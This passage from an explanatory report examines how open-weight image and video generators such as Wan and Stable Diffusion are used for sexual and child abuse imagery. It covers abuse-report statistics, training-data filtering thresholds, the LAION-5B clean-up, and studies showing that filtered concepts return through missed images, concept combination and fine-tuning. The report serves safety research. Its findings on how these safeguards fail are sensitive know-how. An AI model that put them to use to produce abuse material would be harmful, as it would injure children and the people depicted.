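ratio = share of sexual results / share of ordinary results

On Reddit, for instance, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 15.8% of the ordinary results and 40.1% of the sexual ones, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a model family is more prominent in sexual content than in other content. The table gives both percentages for the four families the researchers singled out.

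| Model family | Reddit: ordinary / sexual | Models on Civitai and the archive: ordinary / sexual | Videos on Civitai: ordinary / sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16 / 40 | 41 / 62 | 91 / 94 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24 / 46 | 9 / 8 | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 9 / 6 | 24 / 16 | 3 / 5 |
| LTX-Video | 11 / 0.5 | 3 / 6 | 6 / 1 |

Kamachee and colleagues describe all four models as disproportionately used for sexual content, but the evidence is strong only for Wan, whose ratio is above 1 on every measure. The other three are each above 1 on only one. The ratio can also mislead. Wan's is close to 1 for videos on Civitai only because people used it to make nearly all the videos there, sexual or not.

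Search results are a rough measure. Some of the names the researchers searched for, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", are also ordinary words. More importantly, the results cover all sexual content, including lawful videos of invented adults. Searching directly for non-consensual videos would have been legally and ethically risky, so the researchers assumed that models popular for sexual content in general were also popular for non-consensual videos.

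The 4chan study helps check that assumption because it examined the abusive videos themselves. The detector attributed 66.5% of them to Wan, close to Wan's 62% share of sexual models on Civitai and the archive. HunyuanVideo came second with 7.3%. It was also second in the sexual search results everywhere except Reddit, where Stable Video Diffusion was slightly ahead of Wan, perhaps because searches still return old discussions of the 2023 model.

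People also used closed video models. Kamachee and colleagues ran the same Reddit searches for Grok Imagine, which xAI had deliberately allowed to make sexual videos. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results, with a ratio of 0.58. They collected those figures in November 2025, before the wave of Grok images on X that began in late December.

### What the harm statistics count

Nobody can count the abusive pictures that people make on their own computers. Existing statistics come from organisations that receive reports or search for material, and these figures depend heavily on who reports what.

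Reports involving generative AI to the CyberTipline of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 1.5 million for 2025, 22 times the 2024 figure. More than 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, and NCMEC says they concerned possible abuse material in datasets for training AI. Stanford CIS, citing a Bloomberg investigation, says Amazon found the files by comparing its training data with a database of known material. The files showed real abuse and were not the output of an image generator.

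NCMEC sorted many of the other reports by type:

- more than 7,000 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material;
- more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt;
- more than 145,000 concerned users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt;
- more than 133,000 did not contain enough information to tell how anyone had used AI.

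Changes in reporting also partly explain the earlier rise. The CyberTipline form had no option for marking a file as AI-generated until October 2023, and companies have rarely used it since. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The staff figure is more useful because it counts actual files. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender knew the child.

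The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts look at each picture themselves, so its figures are smaller and easier to interpret. They confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation reports this as a 26,385% increase, a percentage that is so large mainly because the 2024 count was so small. If the two yearly totals are comparable, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

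IWF (2026) found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the count as 6,310, about 40% above the 2025 total. A British service that helps children get intimate pictures of themselves taken down received 420 reports from children of apparently faked or manipulated images in the same period, compared with 397 in all of 2025. AI-generated material was still a relatively small share of the abuse imagery the IWF dealt with in 2025.

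None of these totals shows how much of the material came from open-weight models. Based on what offenders say to each other, IWF analysts report that open models remain their preferred tool. IWF also describes dark-web forums that advise against services such as Grok Imagine or ban people who try to use them for this purpose. Members worry that the company running the service could keep records and identify them.

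## Stable Diffusion 2 and the removal of sexual images from training data

Fine-tuning and adapters build on what a base model can already draw, so a developer might make abuse harder by leaving some images out of the base model's training data. Stability AI tried this by removing sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released on 24 November 2022, three months after the first version. To undo the removal, users have to collect explicit pictures and fine-tune the model on them, or find a version that someone else has already fine-tuned.

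### How a score and a threshold select images

Nobody can sort billions of pictures by hand, so developers use a classifier. LAION provided one for its LAION-5B dataset, the source of Stable Diffusion's training pictures. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* describes a small model that takes a picture's CLIP vector and returns a number p between 0 and 1, where 1 means explicit. The developers choose a threshold τ and keep a picture x only if

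p(x) < τ

A low threshold is strict because it excludes any picture that the classifier rates as even slightly likely to be explicit. A high threshold excludes only those rated almost certainly explicit.

The classifier makes mistakes, so every threshold lets some explicit pictures through (false negatives) and removes some harmless ones (false positives). Here is an example with invented numbers, for a collection of 1,000 pictures of which 30 are explicit:

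| Threshold | Explicit pictures that stay in | Harmless pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 of 30 | 150 of 970 |
| 0.5 | 6 of 30 | 20 of 970 |
| 0.98 | 20 of 30 | 1 of 970 |

Changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier.

LAION recommended a threshold of 0.5 to exclude the most explicit images, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023). LAION reported that the classifier was right for 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled test pictures. The same error rate across more than five billion pictures would mean around 200 million mistakes. The figure also counts missed explicit pictures and wrongly flagged safe ones together, so it does not show how many explicit pictures a developer would miss.

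The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined three image classifiers of this kind, two of them built on CLIP, and warned that automated filtering can amplify prejudices. For instance, if a classifier often mistakes ordinary pictures of women for pornography, the filtered training data will contain fewer pictures of women.

### What Stability AI removed, and why

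Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1, far stricter than LAION's recommendation. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls this value "conservative". The company trained the new model from scratch, with 550,000 steps on small pictures and 850,000 on larger ones. Fine-tuning version 1 on the filtered data would probably have left intact much of what the network had already learned about explicit pictures.

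Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the decision on the chat service Discord. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

His argument depends on the ability of image generators to combine subjects they learned separately. A model can draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen a photograph of one. Likewise, a model that has learned about children from family snapshots and about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine them, even if its training data contains no abuse material. The developer of an open-weight model cannot refuse such requests after release, so it has to leave out one of the two subjects beforehand. Mostaque said no critic had given him a comprehensible reason to publish a model with both.

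But he also reassured critics that they could fine-tune sexual content back in, and compared the model to a pizza base that the community could top as it liked. Anyone who added sexual content back would recreate the combination he had just ruled out. His argument therefore justifies filtering only as an obstacle, and its strength depends on how hard the filtering was to undo.

### The users' protest

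Many users called the change censorship. One asked on Discord, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?", as Whiddington reported in *A Top A.I. Art Generator’s Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work*. Creative Bloq collected comments from other users, who argued that the choice belonged to the person using the model. One complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Unstable Diffusion, a community project for sexual images, planned to raise money for unrestricted models of its own.

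Some users were not worried because they expected the community to restore whatever was missing. Whiddington also predicted that other people's versions would soon remove the restrictions.

Users were also angry that adding phrases such as "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" (a game artist) to their prompts no longer had the desired effect. Some suspected that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the training data. Mostaque denied this and blamed the new text encoder. Version 1 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on an undisclosed dataset with many celebrities and artists in it. Version 2 used OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own data, with fewer of both.

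The new encoder makes the filter's effect harder to judge. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion for NCII mostly targeted celebrities, so a model that responds less well to their names is less useful for that purpose, whether or not the developers filter out nudity.

### A looser threshold after two weeks

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to get good pictures of people. The strict threshold had evidently excluded many ordinary photographs along with the pornography.

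Stability AI said that the new filter was less aggressive but still removed adult content. The model card, which Microsoft reproduces in its model catalogue as *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, gives the new threshold as 0.98, near the other end of the scale, so a picture that the classifier scored at 0.95 would have stayed in the training data. The company's claim was therefore true only of pictures that the classifier rated as almost certainly explicit. Neither the announcement nor the card gives the number of explicit pictures that returned. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Version 2*, the notes accompanying the code, adds that the company had reconsidered the assumptions behind 2.0 and consulted LAION-5B's author.

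Stability AI made version 2.1 by taking the 2.0 model for larger pictures and training it for 55,000 more steps at the old filter threshold, then 155,000 at the new, looser one. The steps listed on the model cards add up to about 1.9 million, so only 8% of the training used the looser filter. For the smaller-picture version, Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* lists 220,000 steps at a threshold of 0.98, or about 14% of the total.

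The training data paragraph on the 2.1 model card still gives the threshold as 0.1, so anyone who checked only that paragraph would conclude that 2.1's filter was as strict as 2.0's.

### The same prompts on both versions

Schramowski's tests directly compared versions 1.4 and 2.0. Besides the neutral descriptions of people from different countries, they used 4,703 prompts that Stable Diffusion users had written, collected by searching for keywords in seven categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. The table gives the share of pictures that classifiers flagged.

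| Prompts | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral descriptions of people | 36% | 12% |
| Sexual category | 35% | 29% |
| All seven categories | 39% | 40% |

Filtering cut unwanted results from innocent prompts by two-thirds. In the sexual category, the share of images flagged fell by only about a sixth, to 29%. This probably understates the effect, because one of the classifiers looks for anything offensive and, as Schramowski notes, also flags some unobjectionable pictures. Some of the 29% may have contained no nudity. The overall figure hardly changed, as expected, because Stability AI had not filtered out violence or the other categories.

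Schramowski also tested Safe Latent Diffusion, a technique that steers the picture away from unsafe subjects as the model generates it. On version 1.4, with no change to the training data, it reduced the flagged share in the sexual category from 35% to 6%, a much better result than 2.0 achieved with filtered training data. But the technique is part of the code around the model, so people who want explicit pictures can leave it out. Filtering the training data had a better chance of hindering them.

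### What people made with each generation

Kamachee and colleagues studied how people used three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. The third was SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. They compared the number of altered models that had a sexual-content tag with the number of other altered models. They also searched for images with the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". The row for other models is calculated from their counts and ratios.

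| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-content models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models (approximate) | 75,700 | 930 | 27,600 |
| Image search results, three terms | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 300,000 |

Civitai displays no more than 100,000 results per search. The SDXL total looks like three searches that all reached this limit, and one of the searches for 1.x exceeded it. The true numbers are therefore higher, and these totals do not show whether SDXL or 1.x had more sexual images, although the contrast with 2.x is clear.

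Kamachee and colleagues call this an empirical success for data filtering, but acknowledge that changes in the model's design or the community's preferences may have contributed. Those changes seem to have contributed a great deal. From 1.x to 2.x, the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200, but the number of other models also fell, by a factor of about 80. If people had made sexual models for 2.x in the same proportion as for 1.x, there would have been about 456 of them. There were 186, which is 59% fewer. That is a substantial drop, but far smaller than the 99.5% fall in the raw count, most of which came from people making very few models of any kind for 2.x.

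However, the filter may have caused some of the low adoption. One Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said that people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content. People who wanted ordinary portraits also had a reason to avoid it, since the filter had removed so many pictures of people.

Other reasons had nothing to do with filtering. The new text encoder had weakened popular artist styles and celebrity likenesses, and users had to learn to write prompts differently. Stability AI had also trained the model from scratch, so adapters made for 1.x did not work with it. Generally poor quality is a less convincing explanation, at least for the release as a whole, because Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, found the images noticeably better than before. The Civitai figures cannot show how much each cause mattered.

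### Did users give up, or go elsewhere?

The figures can be read as a success for filtering. Fine-tuning could restore sexual content to 2.x, Mostaque had openly suggested it, and users had predicted that it would happen quickly. Yet only 186 tagged models appeared on a site where people shared tens of thousands for other versions. Replacing the missing training data took more work than disabling an output filter, and few people did it.

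But they had little reason to, because version 1.5 was still available, already drew explicit pictures and had a growing collection of adapters. In *NSFW Filtering*, a post on Hugging Face, R2P2 urged people who made adult art not to move to version 2 for this reason. The count of 186 models therefore shows how few people restored the content when an easier option existed, not how many would have done so if 2.0 had been the only open model.

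For the same reason, total misuse may not have fallen at all. Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL account for 99.7% of the sexual models in the comparison. Someone who stayed with 1.5 could make the same abusive pictures in December 2022 as in October. The filter could prevent abuse only among people who used 2.x and would not switch, such as casual users of a website that ran the new model.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one company's safeguards are worthwhile even if other models lack them. They point to online piracy, where removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14% even though determined people could still find the files. They also note that many people who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a small obstacle might stop. This is a good argument for making abusive tools harder to find, but it applies less well to Stable Diffusion 2, because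 the older model remained easy to find even after the filtered one was released.

Filtering training data would have more effect if the unfiltered models became outdated. If every later open model had left out sexual images, people who wanted to generate them would have had to accept the picture quality of 2022 or retrain a newer model. Stable Diffusion 2 was only a brief test of this, because SDXL was released eight months later.

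It is also unclear whether SDXL supports the argument, because its technical report gives no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed including such content, partly because people used SDXL so much for sexual images. They then treat the pattern across the three generations as evidence that filtering reduces such use. Using the same usage figures for both steps is circular. If Stability AI filtered SDXL's data, the 19,015 sexual models would show that users can overcome filtering when they like the base model enough. Without independent information about the data, only 1.x and 2.x can be compared, and they differed in much more than the filter.

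### Child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B

In December 2023, a year after the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION-5B consists of links and captions, so LAION had not stored the images itself, but anyone who downloaded the linked images to train a model could have downloaded CSAM.

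LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. It then worked with the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to find and remove illegal content (LAION, 2024). It also removed private data that Human Rights Watch had identified.

The clean-up used lists of hashes instead of the classifier. Child protection organisations keep these lists, which contain short digital fingerprints of pictures and web addresses they know to be illegal. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION compared its dataset with more than 16 million hashes, without anyone having to open the pictures, and removed 2,236 links. This total may differ from the Stanford researchers' because they counted suspected material, while LAION counted matches with the lists.

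Hash matching rarely flags a picture wrongly, because it checks for particular known files, but it cannot recognise a picture that nobody has reported before. A classifier can judge unfamiliar pictures, with the errors described above, so the two methods complement each other.

In August 2024 LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. By then developers had been training on the original for more than two years. Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that people still commonly use models trained on the original.

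It is harder to judge how much these pictures contributed to the models' ability to produce CSAM. Three thousand links among 5.8 billion pairs is roughly one in two million. The more important cause seems to be the one Mostaque was concerned about, that models can combine children with adult pornography, because LAION-5B contained vast quantities of both. Removing known abuse material is necessary for the sake of the victims, whose pictures developers would otherwise keep copying, but it does not stop models from combining the two.

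### Filtering in later models

After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users complained that it produced badly distorted bodies, and many blamed the removal of nudity from the training data. That explanation is plausible, because Stability AI had said that the strict filter in 2.0 made people harder to generate, and it advertised "improved anatomy and hands" in 2.1.

Even that earlier case is ambiguous. Version 2.1 had both more training and a looser filter, and either could have improved the hands. The reported damage also came from losing pictures of people in general. A more accurate classifier might have removed only the explicit pictures, so 2.0's problems do not prove that a model needs pornography to learn anatomy.

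Much of the problem with Flux came from adapters for real people's faces. Developers cannot prevent these adapters by removing explicit pictures from the training data. Such filtering can only make it harder to put a real person's face on a convincing naked body.

*MONET* (2026) presents an open dataset for training image generators and describes its filtering in unusual detail. The researchers removed 1.29 million LAION pictures by keeping only those that also appear in the safer version of the cleaned dataset. They then ran three classifiers over the whole collection and removed every picture that at least one of them flagged.

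This rule reduces missed pictures as long as the classifiers make different mistakes. If each one missed 10% of explicit pictures independently of the others, all three would miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. They probably miss some of the same pictures, so the benefit is smaller. The researchers accepted that a false alarm from any of the three would remove a harmless picture. The classifiers removed another 1.19 million pictures, and altogether the collection shrank by 2.1%, to 118.6 million. To check the result, the researchers looked at the 100 pictures most similar to a small set of explicit examples and found nothing else harmful, though they do not claim that the filter caught everything.

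Alibaba published far less about its video model Wan 2.1. In one sentence of the technical report, the company said it filtered inappropriate content using "computed NSFW scores in all training data". It gave no threshold and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. Wan still became the most popular open model for sexual videos.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filtering was apparently not a strong safeguard. It could have failed in two ways, with different consequences for other developers. Alibaba may have used a loose filter that left plenty of explicit material in the data, in which case a stricter one might have helped. Or it may have filtered strictly, and users restored the content because they liked the model. Alibaba's sentence is consistent with either of Stability AI's thresholds, 0.1 or 0.98.

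Kamachee and colleagues studied ten families of open video models and found no mention of filtering sexual images from the training data in the technical reports for nine of them. The developers of one of the nine, CogVideoX, said by email that they had used some form of filtering but did not specify what kind. The researchers read only English-language reports, so they may have missed some information.

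The developers' disclosures poorly predicted how people used the models. Wan had the largest share of sexual videos despite its reported filter, while CogVideoX made up a smaller share of sexual content than of content overall everywhere it was measured. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no filtering, had one of the lowest shares, with 4.4% of the ordinary search results on Reddit and 0.2% of the sexual ones.

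## How a filtered concept comes back

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and Wan 2.1 both said they had filtered sexual images out of the training data, yet people made far more sexual content with Wan. Outsiders cannot tell how much the filters had to do with this, because they have no copy of either model trained the same way but without the filter.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs of models from scratch in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They filtered out pictures of children instead of sexual pictures, then measured how hard it was to make each model generate a picture of a child.

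A filtered concept can come back because the classifier missed some pictures of it, because the model combines things it learned separately, or because somebody fine-tunes the finished model. A better classifier helps only with missed pictures. To prevent a combination, the developer has to remove one of its parts from the data. Once the weights are public, cleaning the original data can't stop people from fine-tuning the model on new pictures.

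### Choosing what to remove

US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. That definition combines two concepts, so the developer has to choose which one to remove.

Stability AI removed sexual content, while the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend, among other measures, removing children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues say nobody had tested whether removing children works. They preferred removing children to removing sexual content because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They define a child as anyone under 18, including in drawings and in pictures that show only part of the body.

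A developer could go further and remove all images of people from the training data. GLIDE's developers did this with their earlier image model and could not get it to draw a person. But a generator that can't draw people is of little use for most of what users want.

### How models combine what they learned separately

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how small image models combine attributes. The models drew only simple shapes, each a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The researchers trained the models on some of these combinations and asked them to draw the others.

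The models learned to draw combinations they had never seen. They first managed those that differed from the training pictures in one attribute, and later those that differed in more. The ability also appeared quite suddenly. To draw a small blue triangle, a model has to get the size, colour and shape right in the same picture, so its chance of success is roughly the product of three chances. Here are two invented cases:

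- 50% on each attribute: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%
- 90% on each attribute: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

This arithmetic also suggests that if filtering makes a model half as likely to draw a recognisable child, it roughly halves the model's success with every combination that includes a child. Those combinations would disappear only if the model almost completely lost the ability to draw children.

Models do fail at some combinations. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a coloured panda, it changed the background or the lighting instead. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) still describes the recombination of familiar elements as a central challenge for deep learning. But these failures are hard to predict, so a developer cannot rely on them as a safeguard.

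Combinations are difficult for classifiers too. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) examines pictures that are harmful only because of how they combine harmless elements. Training one detector on such pictures raised the share it caught from 21% to 91%, but detectors remained unreliable on pairs of elements that were not in their training data.

### Counting the attempts

Image generators start from random noise, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. Creţu and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. Let r be the probability that one query, meaning one request for a picture, produces what the user wants. The probability that n independent queries all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

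1 − (1 − r)^n

The difficulty Q is the smallest n for which this value reaches a chosen level, which the researchers set at 95%.

| Chance of success per query, r | Queries needed for 95%, Q |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 59 |

With r = 0.25, for instance, ten queries give a 94.4% chance of at least one success and eleven give 95.8%, so Q is 11.

Even a filter that makes 95% of queries fail leaves the user needing only 59. Creţu and colleagues turn this into a test of security by adding up the time a user has to spend:

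t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and t_max is how long the developer wants to delay the user. If each picture takes five seconds and the user does not alter the model, a delay of one year would require a Q of about 6.3 million, so only about one query in two million could succeed.

Developers of both closed and open-weight models have to make Q very large, but developers of open-weight models also have to make t₁ large, because their users can alter the model, which users of a closed model usually cannot do. Creţu and colleagues say that altering the model should ideally take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch. With existing methods, it takes less than an hour on hardware that anybody can rent cheaply.

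### The pictures that a filter misses

Before training any models, Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated ways of finding images of children in a dataset. Some estimated ages from faces, some used models that answer questions about a picture, and some searched the captions. They tested these on 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web images. Human labellers had found a child in 1,675 of the pictures and none in 8,262, and disagreed about the rest.

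The best method, which used both images and captions, found 93.9% of the images of children (about 1,573) and missed about 102. It also wrongly flagged 35.0% of the other images (nearly 2,900), so almost two-thirds of the images it flagged were false alarms.

The researchers used this method to filter all of CC3M, and then estimated how many child images remained:

1. The collection has 2,267,817 pictures.
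2. About 41.9% of them show people, which is roughly 950,000 pictures.
3. About 16.9% of those show a child, which is roughly 160,600.
4. The filter misses 6.1% of those, which leaves about 9,800.

The researchers also filtered LAION-Face, which contains 34.3 million LAION pictures with faces. The most accurate method for that set would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, so they used the same method as for CC3M. That method found only 87.3% of the images of children in LAION-Face and left about 519,000 in the set.

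It is hard to say how few training pictures of a subject are too few for a model to imitate it. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many Stable Diffusion needs to imitate a particular person or art style recognisably. They chose people and styles that appear in the training data anywhere from a few times to many thousands of times, and compared the model's pictures of each with real ones. Imitations became recognisable at 200 to 600 training pictures, depending on the subject and the model version. This estimate assumes, among other things, that the model finds all faces equally easy to learn.

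"Child" is a much broader concept than one person's face, so its threshold could be quite different. But if it were around 600 pictures, a filter would have to find 99.6% of the child images in CC3M. In a collection of two billion pictures with the same share of children, the filter could miss only about one child image in 230,000, whereas the best automated method missed about one in 16.

### What the filtered models still drew

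For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on the complete data and another on the filtered data, otherwise identically. Testing for actual CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they prompted the models to generate a child wearing glasses. Glasses stood in for sexual content, the part of the combination that the developer leaves in the data.

The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures, and each picture received about five ratings. An attempt counted as successful if a rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers prompted the filtered models in two ways, one of them automated.

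| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed, filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Queries needed, filtered model with automated prompting | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering reduced the success rate, and raters were significantly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. But a Q of 12 means between 22% and 24% of queries succeeded, so someone generating a picture every few seconds would get a successful one in about a minute. Creţu and colleagues say filtering added only a few queries to the number the unfiltered models needed.

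The most likely explanation is that the filters missed some pictures of children. The filtered LAION-Face data contained about 50 times as many child images as the filtered CC3M data, and the LAION-Face model needed fewer queries. But the two datasets also differ in size and in how many faces they contain, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The models may also have generated children partly from what they learned from pictures of adults, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the missed pictures.

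The change in apparent age matters more than the query counts show. Children in the filtered models' images looked about 15 on average, roughly twice as old as those in the unfiltered models' images. Teenagers are probably harder for a classifier to distinguish from adults than small children are, so more pictures of them may have stayed in the training data. Q counts a picture of a 17-year-old as a full success. If the researchers had counted only pictures of young children, Q would have been higher and the filter would have looked more effective. Some of the people whom raters judged to be teenagers could also pass for young adults, so these successes are less clear-cut than those of the unfiltered models. Even so, the filter did not solve the problem, because a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

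Glasses are also a simple substitute for CSAM. The test pictures mostly showed faces, and the people were dressed, whereas CSAM involves bodies and poses that a small model might draw badly or not at all. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not be equally good at generating both, and that they cannot legally check this. The query counts therefore don't estimate how many attempts it takes to produce CSAM.

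The models were also trained on far less data than Stable Diffusion, at most 34 million pictures rather than billions. The researchers expect larger datasets to make abuse easier, because more child images would get past a filter with the same accuracy and the model would be better at combining concepts. That is plausible, but they did not train a large model to check. They trained only one filtered model per dataset with their main filter, always using the Stable Diffusion 1.x architecture. They expect similar results for later architectures but did not test them.

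### What fine-tuning restored

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more query than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed the same number as its own. The children in the generated pictures still looked somewhat older, by an estimated 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 for LAION-Face after adjusting for the pictures' style and quality.

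They also used DreamBooth, which teaches a model one particular subject, on photographs of three child actors who became famous after the training data was collected. Raters saw no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered models in whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or resembled the right child. The test was small, with ten pictures of each child per model and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest difference. But the result makes sense, because the user supplies the kind of pictures that the filter removed.

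All these models had learned from at least some child images, so fine-tuning might only have strengthened an existing ability. Creţu and colleagues tested whether it could also teach a model a completely absent concept, using Sprigatito, a green cartoon cat from Pokémon. The character first appeared in a game in November 2022, after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model's training data was as free of it as a perfect filter could have made it.

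About a hundred attempts at prompting produced no picture of Sprigatito. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the name's letters scrambled. The fine-tuned model could then draw the character but could not reliably give it glasses. After more extensive fine-tuning, it succeeded in 85 of 100 pictures.

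The failed prompts suggest that perfect filtering can work as long as nobody alters the model. Stable Diffusion could draw cats and cartoons, but it did not combine them into this character. The later successes show that the same filtered data gives no lasting protection once people can fine-tune the model.

A cartoon cat is an imperfect stand-in for a child, because the model had already been trained on many similar drawings and had to learn only one new character. A model trained without images of anyone under 18 would have more to learn, though its training data would still include many adults, who share most of a child's features.

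Okawa and colleagues, by contrast, found in experiments with shapes that fine-tuning was generally insufficient to teach a model new abilities. But their models were trained on only a handful of shapes and colours, and the researchers warn against applying the findings directly to large models. Stable Diffusion's much broader training probably gave fine-tuning more to build on, so the Pokémon test is the better guide to published image generators.

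### The cost to harmless pictures

Filtering out photographs of children also removes whatever else is in them. Creţu and colleagues looked at playgrounds, mothers and women, three concepts that often appear with children. They generated 50 pictures of each concept with every model and again asked people to rate them.

Playgrounds nearly disappeared from the LAION-Face model's results. Raters' confidence that they were looking at one fell by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces in playgrounds presumably belong to children, so filtering out children also removed most of the playgrounds. The CC3M model showed no significant loss with the same filter, because more than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained.

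Raters judged the mothers in the filtered models' images to be older than those in the unfiltered models' images, by 12.5 years for CC3M and 8.8 years for LAION-Face. The filtered LAION-Face model also more often drew women and mothers as paintings or other stylised images.

Some of this damage came from the filter wrongly flagging harmless pictures. A filter that made fewer of these mistakes, but found slightly fewer children, eliminated the age shift for mothers in the LAION-Face model. But on CC3M, a less aggressive filter significantly reduced the number of recognisable playgrounds, which the main filter had not done. A standard score for overall image quality did not change significantly in most comparisons, so a developer who checked only that score could have overlooked all these effects.

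In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this loss by training on the unwanted pictures and isolating what the model learns from them. Their network has a separate branch for forbidden subjects and a shared branch for things like lighting and composition. After training, the developer detaches the branch for forbidden subjects and keeps the rest.

In one test, the permitted subjects were dogs and related animals, and the forbidden ones were the other 869 categories of a standard image collection. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested subject in pictures from the version built on Stable Diffusion's network design.

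| Training | Permitted subjects | Forbidden subjects |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Permitted pictures only | 80% | 2% |
| All pictures, forbidden branch detached | 81% | 0% |

The method blocked forbidden subjects about as well as filtering did, with a small gain on permitted ones. The developer has to know in advance which subjects to isolate and recognise them in the training data, so missed pictures remain a problem. A developer could publish such a model without the forbidden branch, but people could presumably still fine-tune it on pictures of the missing subject, as they can with a filtered model. The developer would also have to exclude CSAM from training altogether, since it is unlawful to train even a detachable branch on abuse images.

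### No protection, or added effort?

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out images of children offer limited protection to closed models and "no protection to open-weight models". Kamachee and colleagues cite the study and agree that enough fine-tuning can always restore filtered content, but they still consider filtering a substantial barrier because people must fine-tune the model before they can misuse it. They discuss removing sexual images, which Creţu and colleagues did not test, but users can fine-tune either kind of filtered model.

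Creţu and colleagues are concerned with CSAM offenders, who already break the law, often use sophisticated tools to exchange material, and may share costs and wait days for a result. Having to fine-tune a model for an hour will not stop them, but it might stop some of the unskilled teenagers whom Kamachee and colleagues also consider.

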